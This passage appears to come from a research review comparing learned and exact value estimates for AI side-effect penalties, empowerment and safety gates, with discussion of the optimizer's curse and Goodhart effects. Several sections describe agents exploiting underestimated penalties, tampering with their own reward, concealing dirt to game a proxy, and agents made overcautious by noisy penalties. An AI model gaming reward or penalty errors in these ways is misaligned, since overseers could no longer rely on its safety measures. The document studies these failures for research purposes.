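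Turner and colleagues attribute all seven of the penalized agents' failures to how the penalties are defined. The off-switch is the clearest case, since the one-step penalty for disabling it is only 1 even with exact values. SCALE is 249 in that example, so the penalty reduces the agent's reward by only 0.67/249, or about 0.003, while the goal is worth 1. The AUP planner passes because of its longer rollout.

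A longer look ahead does not catch every delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens its front door to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so even with exact values, leaving the door open adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

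The effect of the discount factor is harder to interpret. Turner and colleagues attribute the decline in the crate world as γ approaches 1 to slower learning. The arithmetic of Q-learning supports this explanation, since getting halfway to the exact value of a constant reward takes 173 updates at γ = 0.996 but 693 at γ = 0.999. However, changing γ also changes the exact penalty. At low values of γ, the auxiliary values depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurs a large penalty. Running an agent with the exact penalty at each value of γ would show how much of the decline comes from learning.

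One earlier result separates the effect of the learned values from that of the rest of the training. Turner blamed online learning for the agent's interference in the sushi test, where planners using the same learned values behaved well. The values were therefore good enough for a planner, though nobody reported how close they were to the exact ones.

Tuning a penalty's weight can also hide estimation errors. In their earlier experiments on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues approximated the values for the attainable-utility penalty from the states and transitions the agent encountered. They then chose the weight for each penalty in each environment that gave the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. If every learned penalty were half its true size, they could end up choosing double the weight, and the agent would behave as if the penalties were right.

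Later versions of AUP also rely on estimates. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applies the method to SafeLife's larger worlds using a single learned auxiliary reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) computes a similar penalty from estimated values of imagined situations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent runs.

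### Learned and exact maps of empowerment

Researchers have compared learned and exact values more directly for empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

E(s) = max_ω I(a; s′ | s).

Here a is a sequence of K actions, s′ is the state it leads to, and ω is a rule for choosing sequences at random. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in K steps. An agent in the middle of a room that can stay or move in four directions has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three cells, which gives 1.6 bits, and in a pit with no way out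 its empowerment is 0.

Empowerment is closer to POWER than to the AUP penalty, because it gives each state a single number that does not reflect which outcomes the agent could bring about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase and keep the same empowerment, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not discourage the agent from breaking the vase.

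Mohamed and Rezende computed the exact values with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding this maximum when the transition probabilities are known. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of states and with the number of action sequences, which increases exponentially with the number of steps. With five actions, five steps and 400 states, the product of these two terms is 400² × 3,125, or 500 million.

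Their learned estimate comes from images of the world, 20 pixels on each side, and uses a lower bound:

I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)].

H is the entropy of the action sequence, which measures how unpredictable it is. The network q takes the starting and final states and estimates which actions connected them. If q gives the true probabilities, the two sides are equal, and any mistake makes the right side smaller. The bound therefore tends to make estimates too low, but it does not guarantee this for every state, because the final figure comes from another network, which is trained to minimize squared error and can err in both directions.

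Mohamed and Rezende compared learned and exact empowerment at every location in three worlds with at most 400 states each. Empowerment was highest at the center of a large room, at the center of a cross-shaped room, and near both doors in a two-room world. The learned and exact heat maps matched. For the two-room world, the paper reports a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90.

These two figures measure different things, since squaring a correlation of 1.00 would give an R² of about 1. The lower R² probably measures how close the estimates are to the exact values, while correlation ignores errors of offset and scale. For example, both figures would result if every estimate were too low by about a third of the map's standard deviation. A constant offset like this doesn't affect the choices of an agent that only looks for the highest value.

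### Why a good map is not enough

Learned and exact values can have a correlation of 1.00 even when one estimate is wrong enough to attract an agent. Suppose a world has 400 states and the estimates are perfect except at one state of average value, which the learner overrates by two standard deviations. The correlation is 0.995, which rounds to 1.00. An agent that seeks high values may go to that state and stay there, so its on-path error would be large even though the average error over all states is almost zero.

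Small errors across the whole map can also matter, because a penalty compares the results of individual actions. Random noise with a standard deviation one tenth of the map's leaves the correlation at about 0.995. But the difference between two noisy values has a typical error of about 0.14 of the map's standard deviation, and the true difference between neighboring cells may be smaller than that.

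The three worlds also had no objects for the agent to move, so it could not take the actions that side-effect penalties are meant to catch, such as wedging a crate or breaking a vase. Mohamed and Rezende then tested worlds with movable boxes, a key and flowing lava, where the learned values produced sensible behavior. They say exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible in such worlds, and they compare some of their results with earlier published ones instead.

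Still, the maps provide a limited test of what happens under optimization. An agent that maximizes empowerment moves toward high estimates, and in all three worlds the highest estimates were in the right places, so there was no false peak to attract it. This result would not carry over to an agent penalized for gaining empowerment. A lower bound tends to prevent false peaks, but an estimate that is too low may leave a real gain unpenalized.

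In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 800 trajectories from language models playing text versions of a 5×5 gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which has 81 configurations with four disks. A network estimated each state's empowerment from the text. These estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 with values computed directly from conditional probabilities.

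The quantity compared was effective empowerment, which measures the control an agent exercises under its current policy. Attainable utility assumes the best possible policy, so an agent that plays badly could have low effective empowerment and high attainable utility in the same state. The agents were trying to reach goals and had no incentive to raise or lower the estimate. The comparison therefore measures how accurate the estimates are on ordinary paths, before any agent optimizes against them.

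Song and colleagues also found a case where the direct calculation was less reliable than the learned estimates. When they reworded the descriptions of the games, the calculation treated two descriptions of the same position as different states, and its errors grew substantially. The learned estimates stayed about as accurate as before. An exact method's results are a usable standard only if it defines states correctly.

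Newer work trains agents on learned empowerment, so errors in the estimate could attract the agent. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate the highest empowerment available in each state from recorded data and use it to guide exploration. They call their maps "qualitatively accurate", which describes the maps' pattern but not the size of their errors. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) proves that a training method of this kind steadily improves the agent's true mutual information if the classifier behind the estimate is exact. The paper adds that neural networks don't meet this condition in practice, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that optimizes an imperfect estimate.

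### An agent that learns the power of a person

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, reward a robot for increasing the power of the people around it. A person's power in state s is

W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ,

where V(s, g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, given the robot's behavior and the person's own limitations. With ζ = 2, reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and a power of 0 bits.

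A tabular learner controlling a robot was tested in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the room. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without learning which cell the person wanted to reach.

The main text describes how to compute exact values in small games but does not compare them with the learned ones. The success of all five runs does not show that the learned values are close to the exact ones, because the robot only needed to rank opening the door above the alternatives. If opening the door doubles the number of cells the person can reliably reach, it adds about one bit of power, and errors of several tenths of a bit would not change the robot's choice. Five successes in five runs are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

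Comparing exact and learned values here would be harder than for AUP. The exact method, backward induction, works back from the final states, so it needs a game in which no state can recur. In a gridworld, states can recur because the robot and the person can return to earlier positions. Heitzig and Potham show that their equations may then have more than one solution, because the person's power depends on the robot's policy and the robot's policy depends on the person's power. A learned estimate could therefore differ from one solution and still match another. Giving the game a fixed length and including the remaining time in the state would prevent states from recurring and leave only one solution.

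Overestimates are the dangerous error here, as in the future-task experiments, because the robot seeks states where the person appears powerful. The robot chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely and none ruled out, partly in case the measure misses something important about power. This randomness should also make the robot less drawn to a single overrated state, although the experiment does not test this.

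### Learned and exact safety sets

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) compares learned judgments of harm to other people with exact ones while an agent pursues its own reward. In the main test world, people ask for water and the agent must serve each request within two steps. The water may be poisoned, and the agent can replace it, but that takes one step. The agent also has a task of its own, which earns it more reward.

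The exact value of an action is 1 minus the lowest level of harm that the agent can still guarantee after taking it. It is 1 if the agent can avoid all harm, 0.2 if a request will go unserved and 0 if someone will be poisoned. A network learns these values. The agent maximizes its own reward among actions with a learned value of at least 0.5, and if there are none, it must take the action with the highest learned value. An overestimate is therefore dangerous if it raises a harmful action's learned value to 0.5 or more.

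Balogh compared the learned and exact sets of permitted actions on 847 state-action pairs, in six small worlds of two types. Two versions of the learned gate, each trained with three seeds, permitted no unsafe actions and led to the same choices as the exact gate from all 162 starting states. A gate that checked only for immediate harm permitted 18 unsafe actions. When the water was poisoned and two steps remained, it let the agent do its own task, which caused no immediate harm but left too little time to replace the water and serve the request.

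This agreement comes largely from the training method. The training labels came from exact models, and Balogh's procedure rejected or shortened any update that would have lost a required judgment. The result shows that a network can keep exact judgments while it learns something else. It does not show that ordinary training would produce them. Without the protection, the same further training led two of the three networks to forbid every action in some states (126 of 162 for one, 18 for the other) and the third to permit 18 harmful choices. The test was deliberately hard because the training objective pushed the network to represent a harmful and a harmless action in the same way.

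In an earlier stage of the same work, the measured error depended heavily on which state-action pairs were averaged. Balogh trained a network mainly on the situations and actions that came up in another agent's current behavior. Its error was about 0.000001 on those pairs but 13–27% over all state-action pairs. Including actions that the agent had not chosen removed the discrepancy. The first error was tiny because the training data came from the agent's current behavior, so it didn't show how inaccurate the estimates could be if that behavior changed.

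Balogh also tested what happens when the learned values become wrong while the policy continues to learn. After training the values correctly, Balogh mixed in a false label of 1, meaning "harmless", for every action. If the false label has weight f, the value of an action that leaves a request unserved moves from 0.2 toward

0.2(1 − f) + f,

which reaches the threshold of 0.5 at f = 0.375. At f = 0.25, some values moved by as much as 0.25, but no decision changed. At f = 0.40, the gate began to permit harmful actions after 27 updates, and at f = 0.55 after 11.

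Across the four weights from 0.40 to 0.55 and all five seeds, the agent took another 129 to 535 updates to start making wrong choices more than once in a thousand. By then the policy had found the newly permitted action, and harm rose to the level of an agent with no gate. An agent that was only maximizing its own reward had found an error in a learned safety measure, but Balogh had put the error there. A gate also permits an action fully as soon as its value crosses the threshold, whereas an AUP penalty that is slightly too low makes an action only slightly more attractive.

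## Do penalized agents seek out underestimates?

There is a general reason to expect penalized agents to seek out underestimates. Anyone who picks the best-looking of several options tends to pick one that looks better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended alternative will on average turn out to be worth less than its estimate.

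A penalized agent choosing between equally good routes picks the one with the lowest learned penalty. If the errors in the penalties are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chosen route's average error is −0.56σ with 2 routes, −1.16σ with 5 and −1.54σ with 10. These values come from Smith and Winkler's figures, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces. An agent may have many more routes to choose from. A 5×5 grid, for example, has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, although many of them share most of their cells and therefore most of their errors.

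Ben-Haim also gives a short proof. Let C be the option with the highest estimate and B the truly best option. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and C's true value is no higher than B's. So C's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. The errors don't affect which option is truly best, so B's error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. C's error therefore averages zero or more.

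The steps before the averaging also hold for biased estimates. If the learned-penalty agent plans perfectly, its on-path gap in the scaled penalty is never higher than the exact-penalty agent's, whatever the estimator. This follows from each agent picking its highest-scoring route, so finding a lower gap in an experiment only confirms the arithmetic. The open questions are how large the difference is, whether the task would have led the learned-penalty agent to its route anyway, and whether any harm results.

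### How large the effect is

Errors in the estimates do harm only when they lead the agent to choose a worse route, so they do none when all routes are equally good. Suppose the true penalized returns of two routes differ by D, and the estimate of each has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The average loss is D times the probability of choosing the worse route, and it peaks at about 0.24σ, when D is about 1.06σ. The average loss is lower for smaller D because each mistake loses less, and for larger D because mistakes are rarer.

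The optimizer's curse is also weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three options with evenly spaced true values, but a simulation error made their published figures too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the correct figures.

| Spacing between options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
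|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 33% |
| 1σ | 0.54σ | 73% |
| 2σ | 0.21σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 0.07σ | 98% |

In a gridworld, the spacing between route values depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose three routes lead to a goal with a reward of 1, each one step longer than the last, and the error in a route's total penalty has a standard deviation of 0.5. With λ = 0.67 and a SCALE of 10, this gives σ = 0.034 in units of reward. At γ = 0.996, an extra step lowers the discounted reward by only 0.004, about 0.12σ, so the curse is almost at full strength. At γ = 0.9, an extra step lowers it by about 0.1, or 3σ, and with the same noise the curse nearly disappears. The high discount factor that worked best in the crate world therefore also makes the choice of route more sensitive to errors in the penalty.

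Correlation between errors can strengthen or weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always match, its average error is zero. For Gaussian errors of equal variance, a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of options halves the curse compared with independent errors.

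AUP compares every action in a state with the same no-op value, so an error in that value can correlate the actions' penalties positively or negatively. When the agent compares two actions that both lower attainable utility, the error shifts both penalties equally and cancels. When one action lowers attainable utility and the other raises it, the error makes one penalty too small and the other too large, which strengthens the optimizer's curse.

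These figures all assume Gaussian errors, which are rarely extreme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results on strong optimization of a stand-in for the true goal. Such optimization remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines these cases formally, without assuming that the goal and the error are independent.

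Underestimates are limited in size because a learned penalty is a sum of absolute values and cannot fall below zero. The learned penalty can fall short of the exact penalty by at most the exact penalty itself, so an action that changes nothing, whose exact penalty is zero, cannot have an underestimated penalty. The worst case is an action with a very large exact penalty and a learned penalty near zero, like route d in the worked example.

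An accurate estimator does not remove the problem. Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined studies that choose a policy with an estimated model and then use an estimated model to report its benefits. Of the 55 papers they found from the past decade in *Management Science*, all but two relied on this method. The reported benefits can be large and spurious even if the model is accurate and well calibrated and the researchers split their sample. This is a reason not to treat a low learned penalty along a penalized agent's path as evidence that the path is safe.

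### The nearest controlled experiment

Smith and Winkler's calculation covers a single choice, but a planning agent makes many, and each affects which ones come next. Karwowski and colleagues tested what happens when such an agent optimizes a faulty reward. They were studying Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The experiments used four kinds of environment: grids of up to 14 × 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip over, random decision processes with up to 512 states, and trees up to nine levels deep. For each one, a true reward function and a second random one were drawn and mixed in different proportions to get ten proxy rewards. Value iteration then optimized each proxy at increasing levels of pressure, from nearly random behavior up to the best policy for the proxy, and the true reward was recorded at each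 level.

To compare environments, Karwowski and colleagues rescale the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalized drop height is the highest true reward at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. (Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make every drop negative.) For example, the drop height is 0.3 if the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, and 0 if it never declines.

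A drop occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 results. The paper's breakdown suggests that these results come from about 1,520 sampled settings, each with ten proxies and two ways of varying the pressure, so they are not all independent tests. Drops were less severe for agents with short planning horizons.

Their explanation represents the possible visitation distributions as a many-sided solid. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both until the path hits a wall of the solid. From there, the path can only slide along the wall.

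Suppose the proxy's direction is 20° from the perpendicular to the wall. Sliding along the wall then raises the proxy by sin 20°, or 0.34, per unit of distance. If the true reward's direction is 30° from the proxy's, on the far side of the perpendicular, the same slide lowers the true reward by 0.17 per unit. If the two directions are only 10° apart, the slide raises both. This is why a more accurate proxy makes a drop in true reward less likely, and why drops tend to come late in the optimization.

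The 19.3% figure does not carry over to learned penalties. The errors in these proxies came from mixing in an unrelated random reward, so they did not depend on where a learner lacks experience. Errors in a learned penalty are likely to be larger in rarely visited states and similar in neighboring ones. They also affect only the penalty part of the reward and can't push the penalty below zero. The rate of drops also depends on how far the proxies are from the true reward, and nobody has measured that distance for AUP. The rate for learned penalties could be higher or lower.

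### Running it with a learned penalty

The design carries over. The true reward would be the task reward minus the exact scaled penalty, and the proxy would be the task reward minus the learned one. With a frozen estimator, both are fixed tables with one number for each state and action, which is all the method requires. The experimenter would optimize the proxy at each level of pressure and record the true penalized return and the on-path gap. At the lowest pressure, the agent acts almost at random, so the gap is close to the average over random behavior. If the gap becomes more negative as the pressure rises, optimization is moving the agent toward underestimates.

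The drop height alone would not show that a penalized agent seeks out underestimates. In the version of the worked example with route d, suppose the agent chooses once between doing nothing, pushing, going around and taking d, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each option's apparent return. As the pressure increases, its average true return rises from 0.41 to 0.52 and then falls to 0.395. This is a drop height of 0.16 when the four options' true returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An unpenalized agent that chooses in the same way never uses the learned penalty, but its average true return still peaks at 0.54 and ends at 0.495, a drop height of 0.06 on the same scale. Some of the penalized agent's drop can therefore come from the task reward, so the experimenter should also run the unpenalized agent at every level of pressure.

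Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy reward, before the true reward can fall, given an upper limit on the angle between the two. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In a small environment, a solver can compute the exact angle for a learned penalty, which would make it possible to test whether the rule loses less reward there.

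### Other exact studies of faulty rewards

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. Suppose the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, and neither of two reward functions gives every policy the same value. Unless the two functions rank all the policies identically, they rank at least one pair in opposite orders. Applied to the exact and learned penalized rewards, this means that almost any error makes the agent rank some pair of policies wrongly, though its best policy need not be in such a pair. With a finite set of policies, the rewards can differ without reversing any pair. The paper's own results cover errors in a learned world model, where a difference without reversals may be impossible even with a finite set. These results would apply to an agent that uses such a model to plan its route.

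The effect of a proxy's error depends on where the error is and how the optimizer works. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a model with a few possible outputs and two faulty proxies. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Under one proxy, an optimizer that can adjust every probability raises it to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as optimization gets stronger. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples raises it to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. A more restricted optimizer ends at 0.60. Under the other proxy, the first two methods lower the true reward from the start. Both proxies have a largest error of 0.9, so the size of the largest error is not enough to predict the outcome.

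Errors that researchers plant are easy for an optimizer to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated three random environments and added a bonus to the three transitions that a bad policy used most. They set the bonus high enough that the best policy under the faulty reward would be a bad one, and the resulting policies ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. Balogh also planted errors, in the form of false labels. Such tests confirm that a large enough error in the right place attracts an agent, but they can't show how often ordinary learning produces such an error.

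An exact solver can also calculate how much an exploit is worth to an agent. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives agents an action that tampers with their own reward and calculates the best policy on 200 sampled layouts per environment. In two versions of one environment, the best policy tampers once or twice and still reaches the goal. Tampering is worth only 0.012 in one version and 0.048 in the other, and a penalty of slightly more than 0.011 or 0.035 per use, respectively, stops it. The same calculation for a learned penalty would show how much the agent gains from each underestimate.

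Sometimes a proxy barely distinguishes good behavior from bad. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a hand-written policy that conceals dirt earns a proxy reward of 24.0 over 20 layouts and a true reward of 0.0, while one that takes dirt to the bin earns 23.9 and 3.6. When the proxy rewards are this close, which behavior an agent learns may depend on which it discovers first. Learning to conceal dirt would therefore be only weak evidence that the agent tends to seek out the proxy's error.

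### Reasons to doubt that agents seek underestimates

Fu and colleagues found almost no relation between shifts in the training distribution and returns, although large shifts in where agents go should hurt performance if agents seek out errors in unfamiliar places. The method that shifted the distribution most weighted the data toward state-action pairs with large training errors, and it performed well.

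This is weak evidence about penalties. The experiment used Exact-FQI, which trains on every state and action, so no part of the environment was missing from the data. The shift was between successive rounds of training, whereas a penalized agent's problem would be a difference between its training data and the path it finally takes. The experiment also measured return, and an agent can get a high return while its penalty estimates are badly wrong. Fu and colleagues also found that broader training distributions generally gave higher returns, which suggests training auxiliary values on varied data.

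A better objection is that agents may correct the errors that attract them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' agents exploited errors in a fixed dataset, but they note that fresh data prevents this when an agent learns online. Chen, Shi and colleagues compared value estimates at the start of each trajectory with the reward that followed. Throughout training, the error was significantly higher for agents that learned from another agent's data than for the agent that collected it. Each true value came from a single trajectory, so the individual measurements are noisy.

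I would expect less self-correction for auxiliary values than for task values, because an AUP agent does not act on them.

According to *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a learner corrects overestimates by acting on them and underestimates by exploring. Suppose the learner overrates a state because it overestimates the auxiliary reward that one action there leads to. The agent can pass through that state many times without trying the action, because it chooses its actions for the task.

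In this respect, the auxiliary Q-functions resemble the passive networks in that paper, which learned from data produced by another network's choices. In about 12 of 57 Atari games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training. Even when the passive network started as an exact copy of the active one, its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. The problem was smaller when the active agent behaved more randomly. The parallel with AUP is a conjecture, and the problem should matter less for the agents in *Conservative Agency*, which store their values in tables and act at random for most of their training.

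Kumar and colleagues found that error can rise even as visits continue, and they give another reason to doubt self-correction. In one test, the value error fell quickly but settled well above zero, although the data covered every transition and the network could represent the right values. They also prove that in some environments with 2^H states, Q-learning on an agent's own data can need a number of updates that grows as γ^(−H). That theorem is little cause for concern in small worlds with a high discount factor, since γ^(−H) is only 1.08 with about a million states (H = 20) and γ = 0.996.

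The most serious objection is that noise raises most penalties but leaves the no-op's at zero, so excessive caution may be the more common failure. With 30 auxiliary functions, an action that changes nothing gets an average learned penalty of 24σ, where σ is now the error in each value difference. If the errors are independent, the lowest penalty among five such actions still averages about 20σ, which is still an overestimate, since their true penalty is zero. The lowest penalty becomes an underestimate, by about 6σ on average, only if all five actions change every auxiliary value by much more than σ.

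But a designer whose agent is too cautious to act will probably lower λ until it acts, which also lowers the penalty for harmful actions. Suppose a shortcut changes five of the 30 auxiliary values by 10σ each. Its exact penalty is 50σ and its learned penalty is about 70σ, roughly three times the learned penalty of a harmless step. If the designer lowers λ until the penalty for a harmless step is 0.01, the penalty for the shortcut is 0.029. A detour with two extra harmless steps reduces the agent's return by 0.028, with 0.02 from penalties and 0.008 from delay. The shortcut reduces it by only 0.019, because it replaces a harmless step that would have been penalized by 0.01. The agent therefore takes the shortcut, even though the learned penalty is too high at every step.

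### What would count as seeking

As that example shows, the learned-penalty agent can have a lower gap than the other agents because it avoids overestimates, even if it never goes near an underestimate. A result should count as seeking underestimates only if the learned-penalty agent's gap along its own path is below zero and lower than the gap along the unpenalized agent's path. The table assumes a perfect planner and uses the same estimator for both paths.

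| Result | Gap on the learned-penalty agent's path | Gap on the unpenalized agent's path | Effect of correcting the underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking | clearly negative | clearly higher | the agent changes its route |
| Chance encounter | negative | about equally negative | the agent may or may not change its route |
| Neither | zero or positive | any | there are none on the path to correct |

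As the shortcut example shows, the penalty can fail even when the result is "neither". The table also depends on the sign of the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the absolute difference between proxy and true reward over the pairs a policy visits. Applied to penalties, that measure would not distinguish an agent that is too cautious from one that has found an underestimate.

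For a trained agent, the experimenter must also rule out a failure to learn the task. Jueng at first mistook such a failure for reward hacking in the experiment with the pit. Errors can also affect training without changing the best policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that policy-gradient training can stall near a bad output if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. An underestimated penalty could stall a trained agent in the same way, even if a planner with the same figures would never go near the underestimate.

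## What can be checked when exact values are out of reach?

SafeLife, a test environment for side effects, is far too large for an exact solver. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases it on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid is alive or dead and updates at every step according to how many of its eight neighbors are alive. An agent walks around the grid and earns points by creating or removing living cells. The grid contains green patterns that don't affect the agent's reward, and a careless move can destroy them. The benchmark boards have 26 × 26 cells, which allows more than 10^203 arrangements of living and dead cells.

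In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input, then learned to reduce each view of the board to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A Q-network learned the values for this reward over the next million steps. The researchers then froze the Q-network and trained a new agent with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps.

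The table compares this agent with an unpenalized one. The last column describes an agent with a much simpler penalty, which applies to any difference between the current board and the starting board.

| Task | AUP side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP reward, relative to no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy (build patterns) | 27.8% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
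| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn (cells also appear at random) | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |
| prune-still-easy (remove red cells) | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |

### Good behavior without accurate values

A low side-effect score is poor evidence that a learned penalty is accurate. The simple penalty doesn't use attainable utility, yet it led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks. The AUP agent also stopped moving when the researchers raised the final λ well above 0.5, and an agent that never moves disturbs very little, even if its penalty is wrong.

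A high score is just as hard to interpret. On prune-still-easy, the Q-network may have been wrong, the auxiliary reward may have depended too little on the green patterns, or λ may have been too low. The score also uses a different baseline from the penalty, since it compares the green cells at the end of the episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli describe the learned Q-function as a "stand-in" for the optimal one. They made it by modifying the value function in PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm they used to train their AUP agents. PPO's value function estimates how much reward the current policy will collect, and that amount can't exceed the attainable utility. The learned values could therefore be too low even if the network estimated that amount perfectly.

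In one case, the researchers presume that the Q-functions were poorly learned because the auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. The autoencoder in this case compressed each view to as many as 64 numbers instead of one, and side effects usually increased. Their evidence of poor learning is how quickly the auxiliary reward rose during training. This evidence is indirect because a network can accurately estimate the value of a bad policy. The researchers also don't know why using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave surprisingly poor results, when adding more had helped in the gridworlds.

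### Lower bounds from rollouts

An experimenter can save a state in the simulator, take an action, follow any policy from there and add up the discounted auxiliary reward. Attainable utility is the expected total under the best policy, so the average over many rollouts is a lower bound on it, up to sampling error. In SafeLife, the million steps of auxiliary training already produce a policy that can be used for these rollouts.

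If the learned value is clearly below the rollout average, it is too low. If it is above the average, the learned value may be too high, or the policy may be suboptimal.

The SafeLife agents used a discount factor of 0.97, so an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 per step can total at most 33.3. Stopping a rollout after 200 steps omits less than 0.08 of this and can only lower the bound, which remains valid. Sampling error matters more. The standard error is at most 16.7/√n for n rollouts, or 0.37 for 2,048. (In a level without randomness, a deterministic policy needs only one rollout.)

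*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) checks learned values in simulated control tasks using 2,048 rollouts for each of 256 state-action pairs from the training data. A check on a penalty should instead use pairs from the penalized agent's path and repeat the rollouts with the no-op as the first action. For SafeLife, this check would require about 210 million steps. At 2,000 steps per second on one processor core, the simulation would take about 29 hours, plus the time the policy needs to choose its actions.

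In other settings, valuing every action can take too much computation to be practical. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) estimates that doing this for 30 runs of agents that repair computer networks would take 114,520 resumed episodes and 6,000 GPU-hours.

A trained policy's expected return is a lower bound on attainable utility, and the bound is close only when the policy is nearly optimal. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested PPO on 155 environments with known optimal returns. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of them. In the other 60, a bound from the trained policy would have been below the exact value at the starting state. Training several policies and keeping the best improves the bound, but the experimenter should then estimate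 that policy's return from fresh rollouts. Otherwise the estimate tends to be too high, because a policy can be selected for lucky rollouts (the optimizer's curse).

Rollouts have already shown that learned values can be too flat, an error that would matter for AUP. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied language models training on math problems. At points along each answer, they ran 128 to 256 continuations to estimate the chance that the model would reach the right solution. This chance often changed sharply between nearby points, while PPO's learned values stayed comparatively flat. The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a maze with holes where the true values are known. As the researchers enlarged the maze and kept the training settings fixed, the learned values became smoother and less accurate.

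An AUP penalty is the difference between two values that are often close together, so flattening could make the penalty too small even if the values are right on average. It is unclear whether this happened in SafeLife. Li and colleagues attribute part of the flattening to rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode, which give every step the same target, but SafeLife's auxiliary reward arrives at every step. Their other explanation, that neighboring states produce nearly identical updates, could apply to SafeLife.

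### Upper bounds from an easier problem

Solving a relaxed version of the environment, in which the agent can do everything it could before and more, gives an upper bound on the true best value.

*Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (El Shar and Jiang, 2020) computes an upper bound on the true value by letting the agent see future random events before it acts. This bound can be very loose. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 whenever the agent correctly guesses a coin toss. At γ = 0.97, the true value is 16.7, but the bound is 33.3. El Shar and Jiang tighten the bound by subtracting a penalty for the estimated advantage of knowing the future. If the value estimates used in the penalty are exact, so is the bound. They compared their method with exact values on smaller problems, including two gridworlds. For a car-sharing problem with four stations, exact values required too much computation, so they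 tracked the gap between the upper and lower bounds instead.

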